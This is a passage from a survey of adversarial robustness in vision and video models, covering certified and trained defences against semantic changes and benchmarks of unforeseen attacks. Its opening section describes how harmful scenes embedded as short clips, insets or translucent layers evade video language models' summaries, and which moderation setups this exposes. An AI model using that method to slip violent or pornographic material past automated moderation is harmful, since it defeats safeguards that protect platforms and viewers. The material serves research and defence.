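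In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) inserted material showing violence, crime or pornography into 200 ordinary videos, kept it visible to people, and measured how often five openly available models failed to mention it. The table gives the average share of videos in which the models left it out.

| How the material appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
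|---|---|---|---|
| As a short scene | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| As a small inset throughout | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| As a see-through layer throughout | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Sparse sampling can explain only the first row, because the inset and the layer appeared in every frame the models processed. Cao and colleagues propose two further causes. To save computation, the models merge neighbouring parts of each frame, which can reduce a 14-by-14 grid of descriptions to 7 by 7 and blur small details. The part of the model that generates text may also make little use of what the image encoder detects.

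They tested the last explanation on one model by checking whether its image encoder alone could tell harmful videos from harmless ones. The encoder and the full model did about equally well on harmless videos, but the full model did much worse on harmful ones. So at least some of the information reached the encoder and was lost later.

In these failures, the inserted scene changes what a good summary should contain, but the model's summary changes little. Hosseini and Poovendran's definition of adversarial examples covers the opposite case, in which the model's answer changes although the correct answer stays the same. The closest parallel is the work of Tramèr and colleagues, who altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits.

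This attack is more realistic than most in this section because it needs no access to the model, no queries and no computed noise. The attacker only has to keep the forbidden material recognizable to viewers. The risk depends on how a website uses the model. A moderator that relies on a general summary of the video would be exposed, while one that runs an image classifier on every frame would leave no gaps between samples. The study tested five fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and none of the leading commercial systems.

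Cao and colleagues recommend reading more frames, keeping more detail from each one, and giving the visual input more weight when the model generates text. Reading more frames takes more computation and would also let more of a computed flicker reach the model.

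## Training and proof against semantic changes

Adversarial training and mathematical proof both need a stated set of changes. Training searches the set for pictures that fool the model, and a proof has to cover every picture in it. Write $S(x)$ for the permitted versions of a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. Adversarial training looks for the model $f$ with the lowest value of

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

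which is the worst loss an attacker could cause on a picture, averaged over the training pictures.

A program can easily search $S(x)$ when a norm bound defines it. For semantic attacks, $S(x)$ would ideally contain every picture that people give the same label as $x$, but no program can check which pictures belong in that set. Some researchers therefore defend against a few listed transformations, such as rotation. Others define $S(x)$ using a computed distance that imitates human judgement. A few define no set and test models on attacks not used in training.

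The choice of which changes to defend against matters because protection seldom extends far beyond them. Hosseini and Poovendran expected training on colour-shifted images to have this limit, and the training techniques Gu and colleagues tested hardly helped on neighbouring video frames.

### Proofs for a list of transformations

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose robustness can be proved. It makes many randomly altered copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The usual version adds random noise to the pixels, and the proof covers changes up to some L2 norm. In *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) instead alter the copies with the transformation they want to defend against.

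Brightness is the simplest case. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that smoothing adds one random number to every pixel of a copy. The random numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. Let $p_A$ be the share of copies that receive the most common label and $p_B$ the share that receive the runner-up. An attacker who adds $b$ to every pixel cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer as long as

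$$|b|<\frac{\tau}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28.

If $\tau=0.4$ and the classifier labels 90% of the copies of a truck picture "truck" and 10% "bus", the formula gives $0.4\times1.28$, or about 0.51. The attacker's shift adds to the random shift, so an attack only changes how often each brightness level occurs among the copies. In the worst case, all the errors are at the bright end, and the classifier labels a copy "bus" whenever the total shift exceeds 0.51. If the attacker adds 0.4, any random shift above 0.11 causes an error.

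| Attacker's shift | Copies still labelled "truck" in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 61% |
| 0.51 | 50% |

Li and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, to show that no other arrangement of the errors is worse. They estimate $p_A$ cautiously from 100,000 copies and accept a 0.1% chance of error, so the guarantee is statistical.

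The proof requires that two shifts in a row equal a single shift by their sum. This fails if the program clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, as it must to save an ordinary image file. If the attacker brightens a pixel at 0.8 by 0.4, it ends up at 1, and darkening it by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.8. Li and colleagues certify only the unclipped change, so the guarantee does not strictly cover a brightened photograph with highlights clipped at 1.

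Blurring does add up in the required way, because blurring a picture twice is the same as applying one stronger blur. Hue shifts also add up, since two turns of the colour wheel make one larger turn. The method should therefore extend to the hue half of Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, although Li and colleagues did not test hue. Saturation has the same clipping problem as brightness.

### Why rotation is harder

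Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice does not give quite the same result as rotating it by 30 degrees once. After a rotation, most new pixels fall between the old ones, so the program fills them in by blending the four nearest values, which is called interpolation. A second rotation blends values that are already blends, so the proof for brightness does not apply to rotation.

Li and colleagues instead rotate the picture to many angles $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$ and smooth each version with ordinary pixel noise, which gives an L2 norm within which the answer is safe. If every other angle in the range produces a picture within that distance of one of the versions, the proof covers the whole range. Writing $\phi(x,\alpha)$ for the picture at angle $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the noise, the condition is

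$$\max_{\alpha}\min_i\|\phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2<\frac{\sigma}{2}\min_i\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A^{(i)})-\Phi^{-1}(p_B^{(i)})\Big)$$

The left side is the interpolation error, which stays small only if the angles are very close together. For ImageNet, the researchers used $\sigma=0.5$, so the right side is 0.64 if every version has shares of 90% and 10%. Moving a black-white edge by one pixel changes a picture of this size by about 26, so such an edge may move by only about a fortieth of a pixel between neighbouring angles.

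Because no program can compute the error at every angle, Li and colleagues compute it at extra angles between the $\alpha_i$ and add an allowance for how much it could grow between those. The allowance is larger for pixels far from the centre, which travel further, and for places where neighbouring pixels differ strongly. Checking the extra angles takes little compute because it only compares pictures, without running the classifier. The allowance also covers harmful angles between grid points, which Engstrom and colleagues' grid search could miss.

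The proof also requires painting everything outside the largest central circle black, so that nothing enters or leaves the picture as it rotates. This removes about a fifth of a square picture, including any object in a corner, even when there is no attack.

### What the proofs achieve on ImageNet

Li and colleagues ran their tests on 500 ImageNet pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the method proves that the model's answer is correct throughout the stated range. The last two columns show accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

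| Change | Certified accuracy | Certified model, unaltered pictures | Certified model, attacked | Ordinary model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 70.0% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 59.2% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 72.6% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, up to 30° either way | 30.4% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
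| Change of size, up to 30% either way | 26.4% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Certifying a model against brightness changes lowers its ordinary accuracy only a little and greatly improves its accuracy under attack. For rotation and changes of size, the certified model loses so much ordinary accuracy that it does no better under attack than the undefended model, or does worse. The comparison may overstate the undefended model's robustness, since a better attack could lower its score but cannot lower the certified model's accuracy below the proven figure. Engstrom and colleagues' larger search, which also shifted the images, left an ordinary ImageNet model only 31.4% accurate.

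Each row relies on smoothing chosen for that change, but real attackers combine changes. Li and colleagues also certified blur, shifts, brightness and contrast together, and reached 32.8% with much narrower ranges, such as shifts of at most 10 pixels. Rotation with a brightness change of up to 20% gave 26.8%. None of these guarantees covers a pirate who crops a boxing match, adds a border and tints the picture.

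A certificate also applies to only one starting picture, so a seller of banned goods can still choose another photograph that the model already gets wrong. Certifying an ImageNet picture took about 200 to 2,000 seconds, so a developer could audit a test set this way, but a website could hardly certify every upload.

Training a model for these proofs also slightly improves its accuracy on changes the proofs don't cover. A model that Li and colleagues trained for blur, shifts, brightness and contrast correctly classified 21.9% of ImageNet pictures with heavy artificial corruptions such as fog, snow and frost, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary model. AugMix, a training method that mixes simple random alterations, reached 25.7% but provides no proof of robustness.

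*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduces Semantify-NN, a framework that adds layers in front of the classifier to carry out the semantic change. The enlarged network can take a rotation angle or a brightness setting as its input, so existing proof methods for norm bounds can be used when that number is limited to a range. The brightness proofs include clipping pixel values to the valid range, so they apply to images that can be stored in a file.

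Semantify-NN's proofs tend to be looser. Li and colleagues report that it certified at most 49.4% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with 63.6% for their own method. Neither method covers changes that nobody has written as a formula, such as adding glasses to a face.

### Proofs about motion in a video

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019, published at CVPR 2020) defines the set of allowed changes in terms of movement. It uses optical flow, which gives each pixel an arrow showing how far and in what direction it moves from one frame to the next. The paper studies the maximum safe radius, the size below which no change to the arrows can alter the network's answer. This is still a limit on size, but it suits video better than a limit on colour values, which even a slight movement of an edge can exceed.

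Such a guarantee does not cover Pony and colleagues' flickering lamp or Chen, Xie and colleagues' closing card. It also applies only to networks that process a sequence, so it does not show whether an image classifier will correctly classify the frames around an anchor. For recorded video, a developer can check this without a proof by running the classifier on all twenty neighbours. A proof would be useful for frames not yet recorded, but those may contain new objects as well as new movements.

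### Proofs for generated edits and changes named in words

Changes such as glasses, age or fog have no formula, but a generative model can supply one. Methods such as ApproxLine (2021) and GCERT (2023) prove that a classifier's answer stays the same over a stated part of a generator's latent space. Such a proof could cover every image the generator produces between a face and the same face with glasses. It does not cover a photograph of the person in real glasses or an edit made with other software. The proof also assumes that the generator preserves the label, but Shapira and colleagues showed that strong edits to faces often do not preserve it.

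*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) objects that training a suitable generator requires enough pictures of the relevant kind showing the relevant change. Its certificates use captions instead. A model such as CLIP represents a picture as a list of numbers, and a pair of captions can indicate which direction of change in that list corresponds to "more fog". The method then calculates how far the list can move in that direction before the model's answer changes.

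A simplified version shows why a formula is enough. Let $z$ be the list for the picture, $d$ the direction for fog, $t$ the amount of fog, and $w_k$ the list for the caption of label $k$. The correct label $y$ stays ahead of a wrong label $k$ as long as

$$\langle w_y-w_k,\,z\rangle+t\,\langle w_y-w_k,\,d\rangle>0$$

If the correct label leads by 0.06 and each unit of fog reduces the lead by 0.02, the prediction stays correct up to $t=3$ units of fog. This calculation covers every amount of fog in that range and doesn't require a generator.

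The weak point is the link between $t$ and a real picture. A photograph taken in fog, or edited to look foggy, may not lie on the line that the captions define, because the fog may also move the list in directions that the certificate ignores. The certificate therefore applies to the model's internal representation of fog, and a developer would still have to check how closely this matches foggy photographs.

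None of these certificates covers Song, Go and Jung's attack, which sends written instructions to an image editor. A proof would have to cover every picture the editor might return for every permitted instruction. Certificates in a generator's latent space cover only a specified part of that generator's output, and certificates based on words cover only changes in the direction the words name.

### Training on a distance that imitates human vision

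Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, avoid listing transformations by measuring how different two pictures look. They use LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's intermediate results. A program feeds both pictures to the network, collects the responses in its layers, rescales them and takes the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

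where $\phi(x)$ is the list of rescaled responses. LPIPS does not have to agree with human labels, which Tramèr and colleagues showed to be as hard as classification itself. It only has to estimate how visible a change is.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS distance against human judgment by showing people an original and an altered picture for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. They used seven attacks at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This result compares averages for whole attacks. Predicting how people will judge a single picture is much harder, and the similarity scores that Fazlija and colleagues tested mostly did poorly at it.

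Perceptual adversarial training then works like the ordinary kind, with LPIPS in place of the norm. The attack looks for the picture $x'$ that maximizes

$$\max_{k\neq y}\big(f(x')_k-f(x')_y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,d(x,x')-\epsilon\big)$$

The attack maximizes the highest-scoring wrong label's lead over the correct one, minus a penalty that applies only when the image looks too different from the original. It adjusts the penalty's weight $\lambda$ as it runs, while the faster version used in training follows a fixed schedule for $\lambda$. In one variant, the classifier being trained is also used to measure the distance between images, so the set of permitted images changes during training.

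Laidlaw and colleagues tested this variant on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks it had not trained on: two kinds of pixel noise, changes to JPEG-compressed data, warping and recolouring. They set the strength of each attack so that people would find all five about equally visible. In the column for all five attacks, a picture counts only if the model withstands every one.

| Training | Unaltered | Recolouring | Warping | All five | Strongest perceptual attack |
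|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity noise | 81.7% | 37.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 noise | 75.3% | 31.2% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.1% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Training against one kind of attack can leave a model vulnerable to another. The model trained on recolouring was by far the best against recolouring but failed completely against warping. Perceptual training did reasonably well against both. On CIFAR-10, it even beat models trained specifically on warping or recolouring when tested against the attack they had trained on. It also beat a model trained on all the test attacks together, in about a quarter of the training time. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.8% to 71.6% in the version that did best against the combined attacks.

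The model did not train on these five attacks, but most of what they produce is close to, or inside, the set on which it did train, because LPIPS gives similar distances to changes that are about equally visible. When the researchers searched that kind of set with their strongest attack, the model got almost every picture wrong (last column of the table). Perceptual training comes with no proof that would rule out such failures.

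The set excludes by design any change that people plainly notice. Laidlaw and colleagues give stickers and patches as an example, and the same applies to recolouring a red car green, replacing the background or cropping a film. The set therefore leaves out many of the semantic changes that real attackers can make. A larger limit would include more of them, but a set that includes every recoloured car may also include pictures of other things.

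### Testing with attacks the defender has not seen

Defenders rarely know which attack will come next. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) give the example of advertisers who alter their ads to get past blockers trained on earlier ads. Their benchmark lets defenders train on anything except the test attacks. The first version included two older attacks and four new ones, which optimized snow, fog, striped noise or JPEG data.

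That edition scored each model relative to models trained on the test attack, which would get about 100. When Kang and colleagues raised the L-infinity limit in adversarial training from 4 to 32 colour steps, the model's score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72 to 88, but its average score against the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42 to 32. Choosing a model by its L-infinity score alone would therefore have favoured the one that did worse on average against unforeseen attacks. Training within an L2 limit did better, scoring up to 51, and adding L-infinity attacks to that training hardly helped.

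Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks in a 2023 revision under the same title. The main score is now plain average accuracy across eight of them and can't be compared with the older score. These eight include attacks that overlay wood grain or coloured polygons, warp the picture, or turn parts of it into coarse blocks. The attacker has full access to the model. The last column, taken from the same results, shows each model's accuracy under whichever of the eight attacks lowered it most.

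| Model | Unaltered | L-infinity noise, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
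| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

DINOv2 outperformed every adversarially trained model in the table without any adversarial training itself. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in computer vision has at least partly improved robustness to unforeseen attacks, though not to small pixel changes. But the average overstates the robustness of most of these models, because an attacker does not pick an attack at random. ConvNeXt-V2 averages 19.2% accuracy across the attacks but scores 0% against the JPEG attack.

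A good score on the benchmark is evidence of robustness but doesn't guarantee it. The test attacks are public, so the benchmark works only if defenders choose not to train on them. None of the eight attacks changes an object's pose or follows a written instruction. Some may also be closer to computed noise than their names suggest. The snow attack, for example, sets the brightness of individual flakes. In the benchmark's first edition, the attack's faint flakes did more harm than heavy random snowfall, which suggests that the pattern of the flakes mattered more than how heavy the snow was.

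### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture. To make this workable, they limited the task to telling birds from bicycles. An attacker wins with a picture that is obviously one of the two but that the model confidently labels as the other. The picture can be a photograph, a drawing or an edited image, and it doesn't have to be based on an existing one.

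Human judges replace the norm bound. Several people label each submitted picture as bird, bicycle or "ambiguous / not obvious", and the attack counts only if they all choose bird or all choose bicycle. Defenders may appeal a verdict. Requiring unanimity settles whether the label still fits, which many semantic attacks leave open. It also excludes pictures on which even one judge hesitates, so a model could fail on many slightly unclear pictures and still win.

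The model may also abstain, so it must never make a confident mistake but need not classify every strange picture that anyone could invent. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs. The model may abstain without limit on other images.

Whether abstaining solves the problem depends on the system around the model. At a building entrance, the system can alert a guard when the model abstains. A website could send doubtful uploads to human moderators, although an attacker might flood them with odd pictures. A self-driving car must act within a fraction of a second, and stopping for every unusual bicycle could also be dangerous.

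Defenders have to publish their code and the trained model. Attackers may submit up to ten pictures a day, and the organizers release all submissions weekly so that others can learn from them. A new defence must first withstand every earlier attack. Half of the prize money goes to the first defence that survives for 90 days after the organizers offer a prize for breaking it, and the other half goes to attackers. Surviving that long would be impressive, but it wouldn't prove that the defence can withstand later attacks, and how hard people try to break it depends on the prize. Success with two such different classes would also be weak evidence about a model that has to distinguish a hundred breeds of dog.

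Before opening the main contest, Brown and colleagues ran a warm-up with fixed attacks: two kinds of pixel change, and rotations with shifts. According to the results on GitHub's *unrestricted adversarial examples* page, an ordinary network's accuracy on the five tests ranged from 98.8% down to 2.5%, even when it could abstain on the hardest fifth of the pictures. The main contest was to begin once somebody had conclusively solved the warm-up.

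In April 2020 the organizers reported that Chongli Qin and colleagues claimed to have done so, and that they were checking the claim and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Another directory, Good First Issue, lists the last change to the project's code as 17 September 2020. No results from a full contest seem to have appeared since, so probably no defence ever faced the unrestricted attackers the rules were written for.
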